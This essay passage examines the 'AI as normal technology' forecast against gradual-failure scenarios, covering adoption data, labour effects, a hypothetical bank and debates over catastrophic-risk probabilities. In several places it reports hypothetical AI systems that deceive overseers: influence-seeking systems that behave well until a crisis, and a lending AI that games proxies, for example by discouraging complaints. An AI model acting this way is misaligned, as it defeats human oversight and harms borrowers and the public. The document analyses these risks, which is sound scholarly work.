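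These estimates are only a rough guide. Microsoft, which sells AI, bases them on anonymised data from its own products and adjusts for how many people in each country use other devices and operating systems. Il Sole 24 Ore says the figures count people who use AI for at least 90 minutes a month, while Microsoft's report says they count anyone who used an AI product during the period. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China, which makes the data a weak basis for comparing the United States and China.

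They also do not directly test Ding's theory, which is about how widely firms use a technology in production. A country where many people used chatbots only for restaurant recommendations would score well in the table without becoming more productive.

Infobae reports that the gap in AI use between the Global North and South is widening. It grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but use rose by about 5 per cent of its earlier level in both groups, and very slightly faster in the South, so the ratio between them hardly changed. If both keep growing at that rate, the gap in points will keep widening for years even though the South is not falling behind proportionally.

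The poorest countries face a more basic barrier, which is lack of internet access. Only 32 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93 per cent in high-income ones, according to International Telecommunication Union figures that Bika reports in *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*. In the least developed countries, a basic fixed broadband or similar connection can be a serious expense, and even people within reach of a mobile signal may be unable to afford a smartphone. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak electricity supplies, skills, management and institutions as obstacles. It advises developing countries to adapt cheap, task-specific AI tools to local languages and needs, and to leave building frontier models to others. Like Ding's theory, this advice puts use ahead of invention.

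### Firms

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. In 2025, 20 per cent of firms with at least 10 employees used AI, compared with 52 per cent of firms with at least 250.

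Small firms have less money and fewer specialists, and many of their costs are no lower than a large firm's. If legal advice and software integration cost $20,000, a firm with 10 employees pays $2,000 per employee, while a firm with 1,000 pays $20.

The OECD expects the divide to persist and projects that AI use among large firms could still be nearly 80 per cent higher than the average by 2030. Large firms are now 2.6 times as likely as the average firm to use AI, so the ratio would shrink. But if average use reached 40 per cent, use among large firms would be nearly 72 per cent, and the gap would still be about 32 percentage points, the same as in 2025.

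Few companies that use AI report much profit from it. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Only 39 per cent reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those attributed less than 5 per cent of that profit to AI. These figures are managers' own estimates, and a company can rarely tell what it would have earned without AI.

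For now, small firms that have not adopted AI are probably missing less than the adoption figures imply. The danger to them comes later, because if AI follows the pattern of factory electrification, they will have to learn quickly what large firms are already spending money to learn.

### Workers

Young people use AI the most. Across the OECD, according to IT-Online, 68 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 14 per cent of those aged 55 to 74. Lack of internet access explains little of this gap, because 87 per cent of the older group use the internet. Far more of them said they saw no need for AI (43 per cent) than said they lacked the skills (12 per cent).

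Young people may also be the first to lose work to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025 by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow employment from before ChatGPT's release until July 2025. In the occupations where AI could do the largest share of the work, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 per cent relative to those where it could do the least. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work, and was absent where they use it mainly to assist.

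There are several rival explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made it more expensive to employ software developers. The economists partly addressed these by comparing workers within the same firm, so a general hiring freeze at a struggling company would not produce their result. They also found a similar pattern when they left out technology companies. But this method cannot rule out a shock that affects one kind of job more than another, as the tax change did.

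Another difficulty is timing, because employment of young software developers began to fall in late 2022, when hardly any firm had reorganised its work around AI. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because workers in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI are a small part of the labour force.

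AI probably explains some of the decline in entry-level hiring. A firm can hire fewer beginners without reorganizing, by leaving vacancies unfilled because its experienced staff get more done or because managers expect AI to improve. Slow diffusion therefore protects people looking for a first job less than people who already have one. The experts who will supervise AI in twenty years also need entry-level jobs to start their careers, but no single firm has a reason to solve that problem.

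### Adopting too little and too hastily

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think slower adoption is always safer. People already ask commercial chatbots to explain complicated tax and welfare rules because governments offer little help. If public agencies wait too long to adopt AI, they may in effect hand a basic public service to companies that nobody holds accountable for the quality of their advice. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who blames a "procedure fetish" in American government. He argues that agencies follow elaborate procedures to appear legitimate, but lose legitimacy when they then do their jobs badly.

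Waiting also leaves schools, rural hospitals and other small organisations exposed to attackers who already use AI.

New York City's business chatbot shows how hasty adoption can cause harm. The city released it in 2023 to advise businesses on local rules. The following March, The Markup reported that the chatbot had said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. Small shops that used the chatbot because they could not afford a lawyer were the most likely to believe it, so its errors most affected the people it was supposed to help.

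The remedy for both mistakes is to match caution to the task. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise rules that label a whole field, such as insurance or welfare, as high-risk. A welfare office might use AI to read scanned forms or to decide who gets benefits, and only the second use justifies strict controls. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that regulation can speed up adoption. A US law passed in 2000 helped online commerce grow by making electronic signatures legally valid, and clear rules for small commercial drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots.

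### Harms that surprised people and harms that did not arrive

It is hard to prepare for social harms that nobody can predict. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay on what 2026 would look like. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that those about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

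The clearest surprise is how many people now use chatbots as companions. Users of Joseph Weizenbaum's simple program ELIZA were already confiding in it in the 1960s, but on a much smaller scale. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

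These numbers do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because many people are unwell before they open a chatbot. Some may also find it helpful. Parents of several teenagers who died by suicide have sued AI companies, claiming that chatbots encouraged their children. These claims are hard to prove, as similar claims about social media were, but legislators responded faster this time. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

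Election deepfakes are the opposite case. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected fabricated videos and recordings to mislead voters on a large scale. Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined all 78 cases that WIRED had collected from around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate had lost his voice and openly used a clone of it to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters to avoid government reprisals.

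Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making the same content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in any of the 39 deceptive cases, four of which were financial scams. They also cite a count of false claims about the US election in which "cheap fakes", such as a video slowed down to make a politician sound drunk, were seven times as common as AI-generated content. They conclude that the supply of fakes never limited deception, because fakes are hard to distribute and the people who believe them mostly wanted to believe them already.

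The cost comparison is less convincing for large campaigns. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a fake recording of President Biden telling New Hampshire voters to stay home took 20 minutes and $1 to make. Saving a few hundred dollars per recording is trivial if the sender makes one, but not if the sender makes 10,000 different ones. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that the sender still has to find listeners.

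PolitiFact largely agrees that AI did not drive the most important false stories of the American campaign, though it also quotes a researcher who found that deepfakes did seem to stir up partisan hostility. The collection of 78 cases is also small, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have missed many others, particularly any that circulated privately. It covers only fabricated media from a single year. The later finding that AI can out-argue champion debaters points to a different danger that the study does not cover, a chatbot that persuades voters one at a time.

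The two cases suggest that governments should watch for harms as they appear rather than prepare only for one predicted threat. Narayanan and Kapoor now say they should have made clearer that resilience is meant for these gradual, scattered harms as well as for disasters.

### Whether "normal" excuses the harms

Some critics think Narayanan and Kapoor are too comfortable with the world they forecast. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Audrey Watters (2026) notes that their previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*. She asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal", and suggests that society may have grown used to fraud and deception from the technology industry. She says AI "remains a major societal problem" whether or not it works.

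Watters also argues that "normal" implies that technology always moves towards progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who found that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America. On this view, the direction of a technology depends on who has power, and people can refuse it. She acknowledges that her reading of the essay may be ungenerous.

Part of it is mistaken, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, did not mean "normal" as "mundane", and propose to change who benefits. They want stronger social safety nets, taxes on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, and rules that could oblige those companies to negotiate with publishers. Others have used the phrase "normal technology" to draw attention to harm. *Never mind the botlickers, 'AI' is just normal technology* (2025), an opinion piece in the South African newspaper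 Mail & Guardian, argues that people should focus on AI's harms.

But calling AI "normal" can reassure people even if that isn't the intent. Someone who hears the word may conclude that AI's harms are normal too, and that the sensible response is to wait for society to adjust. The Industrial Revolution was normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and society did adjust, largely because workers organised and reformers forced changes in the law. Refusal of the kind Watters recommends contributed to that adjustment. A school that declines to buy an AI tutor is using the kind of control over deployment that the forecast relies on.

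## Where the forecast parts from stories of gradual failure

A school can decline an AI tutor only if it still has teachers who can do the job and money to pay them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and institutions to keep such choices. Several other writers think people could lose them through many ordinary decisions that each seem sensible at the time, without any AI system escaping or seizing power. These stories of gradual failure are a harder test of the normal-technology forecast than stories of sudden takeover, because they share much of the forecast's picture of how AI spreads.

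### Four stories

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning works by very large-scale trial and error, so Christiano expects it to be far better at persuading Bob than at helping him decide. Police forces could use it to reduce reported crime without reducing actual crime, and investors could grow richer on paper while losing any real influence over what their companies do.

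For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. As society grows more complicated, they have to leave these corrections to AI as well, and the AI systems making them also optimise for something measurable. People do get richer for some time. Well-informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone recognises a problem.

Christiano adds a second danger that makes his story less gradual. Training might produce systems that seek influence. These would be hard to tell from honest ones, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. They would behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack left society too weak to recover from the failure of many automated systems at once.

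The AI researcher Andrew Critch concentrates on competition between companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. In his main story, companies buy software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. They sell goods so cheaply that nobody can persuade a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

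Critch then varies the story so that companies automate engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves and stay part of the system, but it ends the same way. He concludes that making one AI system or one company safe may not be enough, and that societies should also look for ways to reduce competitive pressure.

The story has a gap, because shareholders need food and water too, and an AI system that did what they wanted would not destroy the supply. One possible explanation is that company boards, each afraid of falling behind the others, keep telling their AI systems to work faster and consult the boards less. Every system would then obey its instructions while the results drifted away from what anyone wanted. But for this to happen, companies and governments would have to go years without agreeing on limits that would benefit them all.

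Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because both depend on people. Payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of American output for over a century. Consumer spending, which people fund mainly by working, is about 70 per cent of output, so businesses make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and citizens who obey the law without constant force, which gives them a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse orders.

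If AI could do this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Its rulers depend little on taxing their citizens, so they can keep the army and the elite loyal and give less attention to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, neither of which requires AI systems to plan a takeover. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but lose their influence over the economy, culture and government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs.

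Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's potential. On the decisive route, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. On the accumulative route, smaller harms weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a dangerous total.

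Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has ruined public debate, governments watch their citizens closely, and criminals can easily break into household devices. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

### What both sides accept

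All four stories involve many actors and gradual change, and none requires a single AI system to seize control. Christiano says that faster AI development would make the broad deployment in his story less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore can't answer these stories by showing that AI is spreading slowly through many firms, because the stories begin that way. Slow spread helps only if people use the extra time to change course.

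Not all of the stories stay gradual. Kasirzadeh's blackout and Christiano's influence-seeking systems both lead to a sudden breakdown, and in some of Critch's versions AI develops quickly. Kulveit and colleagues challenge the normal-technology forecast most directly, because their argument doesn't depend on an attacker, a deceptive system or a final shock.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) builds on that argument. It traces a path from capable AI, through widespread use, to people who lose their jobs and cannot afford what they need to survive. Much of its remedy is to manage how society adopts AI and to meet people's economic needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also want the main defences to be outside the model.

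### One bank, two futures

Consumer lending shows where the two accounts diverge. A bank that makes personal loans might at first use AI to score applications while loan officers make the decisions. As the system improves, the officers overrule it less often. Later, rivals begin to approve loans within seconds, and the bank can't compete if an officer studies every application. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with the gradual-failure writers about these three steps. The accounts diverge at the fourth, when the bank decides what its officers should do instead.

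| | Normal-technology forecast | Gradual-failure stories |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4: the bank changes its officers' jobs | Officers test samples of decisions, hear appeals and set the lending rules | Officers approve whatever the system recommends, and the bank stops replacing those who leave |
| Step 5: the system starts to treat some borrowers badly | Officers, customers or a regulator notice, and the bank corrects it | Each borrower sees only one offer, profits are high, and nobody connects the complaints |
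| Step 6: most banks have made the same change | Banks still answer to customers, courts and legislators | AI systems decide which people and businesses get credit, and governments depend on the resulting growth |

A visitor to the bank at the third step could not tell which future was coming. Even at the fourth step, the officers might have the same job titles in both futures.

### Human work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the bank to still need people, mostly to direct and supervise its AI. They argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that even if AI could one day do all the work people do now, people would by then be doing other work, much as factory workers now monitor assembly lines and program robots. They also quote Karen Levy, who has studied truck drivers. Drivers inspect their vehicles, guard the freight, make repairs and do paperwork, so a truck that drove itself on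 the highway would take over only part of the job.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can keep moving to new tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic but a person had to choose which sum to do, whereas AI can increasingly do both. At the bank, the system that scores loans might also learn to write the lending rules and decide appeals. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to fall behind even before AI can do their jobs, because banks and students have little reason to pay for years of training in work that AI may soon take over.

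People have found new work after every earlier wave of automation, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But history is a weaker guide to whether people will find new work this time than to how quickly AI will be adopted. Organisations are slow to reorganise for the same reasons whatever the machine, but no earlier machine could learn the new jobs too.

Today's wages can't show which account is right either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over every task within a fixed time. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The model assumes the full automation that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, so it isn't evidence that wages will collapse, but it does show that rising wages in the early years are compatible with both accounts.

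Why a job exists also matters. The bank's officers can bargain, strike or refuse to carry out an unfair policy if the bank would lose money without them. If it employs them only because the law requires a human signature, they have little power over it, and the bank has a reason to lobby against the law. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to help keep people in control, but on Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, jobs that only regulation preserves would protect human influence much less than jobs the economy needs.

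### What competition rewards

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the bank to supervise its AI mainly for commercial reasons. They write in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". They accept that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, but they think the added risk will naturally restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for close oversight, and they think companies that insist on such oversight may become uncompetitive.

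Which side is right about the bank depends partly on how often its AI makes mistakes. Suppose an officer's review costs $20 per application, a wrong decision costs the bank $2,000, and the officer catches half the wrong decisions.

- If the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, review saves the bank 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $50 per application, so the bank keeps it.
- If the AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, review saves only $10 per application, so the bank drops it.

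The bank stops reviewing every application once the error rate falls below 2 per cent. The natural check that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore weakens as AI improves.

They can reasonably reply that supervision can get cheaper too. If officers review one application in 50, the cost falls to 40 cents per application, and a bank with a million applications a year still checks 20,000 of them. That is enough to find any common fault that the officers can recognise. But it will not help if the officers no longer understand the system's reasons, or if the fault lies in what the bank wants. The second case is a small-scale version of Christiano's problem of measurable goals. For example, a system told to maximise profit might learn to find customers who will run up late fees, and officers checking the sample would see it working as intended.

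Governments can change the bank's incentives by making it pay for harm to its borrowers, as with accidents. Critch doubts that governments will keep strict rules. In one version of his story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. This is not very convincing for consumer loans, because each country can license the lenders that serve its own residents. It is more plausible for companies that sell worldwide and can choose where to operate.

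The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence for the gradual-failure writers' view, because commercial interest did not lead OpenAI or Anthropic to control their agents properly. But both companies then paused some of their work, which they would not have done if competition alone had determined their decisions.

### Seeing the harm in time

Suppose the bank's system learns that people who have just lost a job will accept worse terms, and starts to offer them higher interest rates. A borrower can't see what other customers pay. If she gets into financial trouble two years later, she can't easily tell whether the loan or the lost job caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media had a similar problem, and that regulators were slow to respond.

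"AI as Normal Technology," the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, also concedes that slow regulation would be a problem even if AI spread no faster than it does now. But it is not entirely pessimistic about lawmakers, noting that American state legislatures considered some 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens. That is evidence that legislators are paying attention, though it does not show that the laws work. Lending also starts from a better position than social media did, because American lenders must already tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision.

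Christiano worries that the measures people use to detect harm could stop working. A regulator that counted complaints about the bank might see the number fall because the bank's AI had become good at discouraging people from complaining. Christiano also worries that institutions that promptly fix every small failure might never experience a failure serious enough to force thorough reform but mild enough to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about small failures, which they expect to give people time to learn.

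General prosperity could hide the problem too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society with strong growth, less crime and better public services, but where people have less and less say. They propose tracking influence directly. Statisticians could estimate AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and researchers could measure how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, or how much popular entertainment and news they produce.

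At the bank, a regulator could start by measuring how often officers overrule the system. A low rate would be ambiguous, because the system might be excellent or the officers might have stopped thinking. To tell which, the regulator could add some deliberately wrong decisions to the officers' work and count how many they catch. Both sides could support such a test, which would be cheap and would distinguish the two futures at the fourth step, years before any borrower could prove harm.

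### The power and the will to correct course

Seeing a problem is useful only if somebody can still act on it. US mortgage regulation is an example of late correction. In 1994, Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to ban unfair mortgage lending, but the Federal Reserve issued broad rules only in 2008, after the housing market had begun to collapse. Although the delay was very costly, the Federal Reserve still had the power when it decided to use it, and two years later Congress created a new regulator for consumer finance. Social media is similar so far. Australia barred children under 16 from the main platforms only in December 2025, but it was still able to do so.

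These cases are compatible with the normal-technology forecast, in which institutions are slow but keep their authority. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could take away that authority too. They argue that one institution's attempt to correct another can make matters worse. For example, if AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their work or taxes. Narayanan and Kapoor also want stronger safety nets. Their proposal carries little of this danger while most people still earn wages, but much more if they are wrong that most people will keep working.

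The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but it doesn't show that democracy must decay when a government stops needing its citizens' money. Norway was a democracy before it began earning vast sums from oil in the 1970s, and it still is. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a large outside income. But the Norwegian government still needs people to staff its offices and police force, so Norway is only a partial test of a state that AI could run.

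Kulveit and colleagues also cite the tobacco industry as evidence that economic power can corrupt the institutions that should restrain it. The industry spent decades using its profits to influence politicians and public attitudes. But scientists, courts and legislators eventually prevailed, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022. The correction took half a century, and millions of smokers died in that time.

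Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises the gradual-failure writers for leaving out this kind of resistance. He complains that every feedback loop in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh makes the danger worse. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. He also points out that people respond to what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of advanced AI could similarly cause upheaval before such AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

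Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because these writers do include opposition, though they expect it to fail. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and organise against it, and they propose remedies. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, and Critch imagines citizens asking their governments to shut the automated companies down. Jedlička's claim that they treat society too simply is stronger. He notes that a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI improves itself without limit, explicitly assumes no outside disruption apart from scarce resources. The model is therefore poor evidence that nobody would stop such a process.

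Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Jedlička rejects the idea that technology determines its own effects, and his argument supports theirs on this point. But he expects AI to provoke serious social conflict, so his argument doesn't support their picture of fairly orderly adaptation.

Governments are least willing to correct course where they compete with each other for power. Christiano expects any state that slows down to fall behind economically and militarily. A government that could safely impose strict rules on banks might still refuse to limit AI in its army or weapons industry. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their forecast, so they don't answer the argument where competition is hardest to restrain.

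### Serious harm and irreversible harm

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their emphasis on harms such as inequality and the loss of trust over sudden catastrophe roughly follows Kasirzadeh's distinction between accumulative and decisive risk. They see two differences. Her scenario still relies heavily on cyberattackers and similar threats, while they worry about businesses and governments pursuing their ordinary interests. They also think such harms are "unlikely to be existential, but are still extremely serious".

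The forecasters give no separate argument for "unlikely to be existential", but the judgement fits the rest of their forecast. If people's work stays necessary and institutions can still respond, a society can repair even severe damage, as industrial countries eventually did. If either assumption fails, the judgement loses most of its support.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or ruining its future. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and that the COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence for that point but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Most economies recovered within a few years, partly because the same connections helped countries share research and vaccines. She explains well how several harms could add up to a disaster in her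 scenario, but much less well why nobody could rebuild afterwards.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a better explanation of how harm could become permanent. People regain lost influence by withholding something that others need, such as their labour, taxes or obedience. If nobody needed these things, people would have little to bargain with. The paper cites Millidge, who argues that owning capital would not protect them either. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with great wealth and still lost power to industrialists.

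That example also shows how much the meaning of "existential" matters. The aristocrats lost their dominance, but many of their families stayed rich. If humanity lived equally well but no longer decided its own future, it would be in what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They regard this as an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. Someone who reserves "existential" for extinction or the collapse of civilisation could accept their whole prediction and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that such harms are unlikely to be existential.

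Most steps on the way would be expensive but not impossible to reverse. If the bank stopped hiring loan officers and lost 10 per cent of them each year, it would have 35 per cent left after ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and 12 per cent after twenty. It could still train new ones, especially if other banks had kept theirs. The change would become close to permanent only if almost every lender had done the same and none could risk being slower than its rivals while it rebuilt the skill. Variety among banks, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour for other reasons, is therefore a safeguard here too, but a weak one under the competitive pressure Critch describes, which pushes all banks the same way.

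### How far ahead to look

Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to forecast beyond the world of advanced AI they describe, because they think people will be better able to see what comes next once that world arrives. This is a reasonable rule for prediction, since forecasts of distant social change have a poor record. But it works as a guide to policy only if the decisions people make in the meantime remain reversible. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2002 warning by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a slow decline might take a long time to play out, yet early choices could determine whether it happens.

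Some accounts of gradual failure are set within the decades over which Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread. Kasirzadeh's scenario takes place in 2040. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch placed most of the danger of a gradual loss of control, ending in human extinction, between 2030 and 2040. In these cases, the two sides make conflicting predictions about the same period.

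Other versions could happen much later, and then both sides might be right. Suppose banks keep skilled loan officers until 2055 and lose them over the following 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor would have correctly predicted three decades of slow adoption under human control, but their forecast would not cover what happened when the last officers retired.

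## How large the catastrophic risk is and how the forecast can be tested

Narayanan and Kapoor rank an AI catastrophe low among their concerns but have never given a probability for it. They came closest in an aside in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called her view techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom from AI at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimistic, which implies a figure of roughly 0.015 per cent. They did not offer that as their own estimate, and they argue in the rest of the essay that nobody has good grounds for one.

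"Modest" therefore describes their policy advice better than it describes a probability. They think nobody has shown the risk to be high enough to justify restricting AI development, and want governments to choose measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Someone could accept both points whether they put the risk at one in ten thousand or at 3 per cent.

### Risks that may be zero

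In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course already determined whether it would hit, so the 2 per cent reflected only what astronomers did not know, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, most of the uncertainty comes from events that have not happened yet, and more observation would do little to remove it.

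They class misalignment with the asteroid because the danger depends on assumptions about how AI systems work and how organisations use them. If those assumptions are false for the systems people actually build, that danger does not exist.

Astronomers responded to the asteroid's speculative 2 per cent by measuring more, so the example does not justify ignoring such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They find that strikingly little is known about how criminals actually use AI, and they want governments to fund research on it. They also want governments to count the evidence a policy would produce among its benefits. For example, open models help more researchers study risks, while closed models may make it easier to monitor how people use them.

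Unlike an asteroid, AI changes while researchers study it, which weakens the comparison. Developers keep building new systems, so a finding that today's systems are safe may not apply to next year's.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the 2024 essay that human extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

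A good model can replace a reference class. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Attempts to model AI are much less reliable. Some researchers assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, and then guess how much that is. Even if they guess correctly, they learn nothing about whether people would keep control of it.

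That leaves personal judgement, which people might still trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a record doesn't help with very rare events. One forecaster always gives the exact probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so she also says 1 per cent when the true chance is one in a million. Suppose the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there their scores are almost the same. If ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give, the number of forecasts a judge needs to tell them apart grows as:

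- 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, or about a hundred million forecasts when ε is 1 per cent.
- 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, or about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages unsure forecasters to guess high, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens.

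*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who predicted AI progress accurately. This is a good reason to forecast milestones such as economic effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor support such forecasts. Their thought experiment shows why this reason doesn't apply to forecasts of extinction.

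But if Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is right, no record can show whether 1 per cent is too high or too low. They leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a defensible rule for legislators, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

### The objection to setting speculative risks aside

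Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project call the distinction between speculative and other risks incoherent. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone who knew the future would put the chance of either a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe at 0 or 100 per cent. Alexander and his colleagues accept that AI risk is harder to estimate, but see this as a difference of degree.

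Alexander and his colleagues add that the distinction would be dangerous even if it were coherent. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic. Others replied that very bad outcomes are rare, and that this one depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well elsewhere as it had in China. Waiting for proof was the wrong choice. Alexander and his colleagues think governments should act on their best guess and not treat great uncertainty as if it meant safety.

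Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the AI Futures Project point by point, saying that Alexander mostly talked past them in his response and that they would probably do the same to him in a reply. They had answered part of the criticism in earlier writing, where they say they do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, only to using these particular numbers to justify policy. They also do not assume that AI is safe because the risk is uncertain, since they recommend early warning systems and readiness to change course.

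The objection about nuclear war shows that no sharp line separates the two kinds of risk. The coronavirus is a less convincing parallel, because forecasters had past pandemics as a reference class and new case counts every day. Even so, it shows that waiting for evidence is harmful when the danger grows faster than the evidence. The practical disagreement is about whether governments may restrict AI before the evidence arrives.

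### What others estimate

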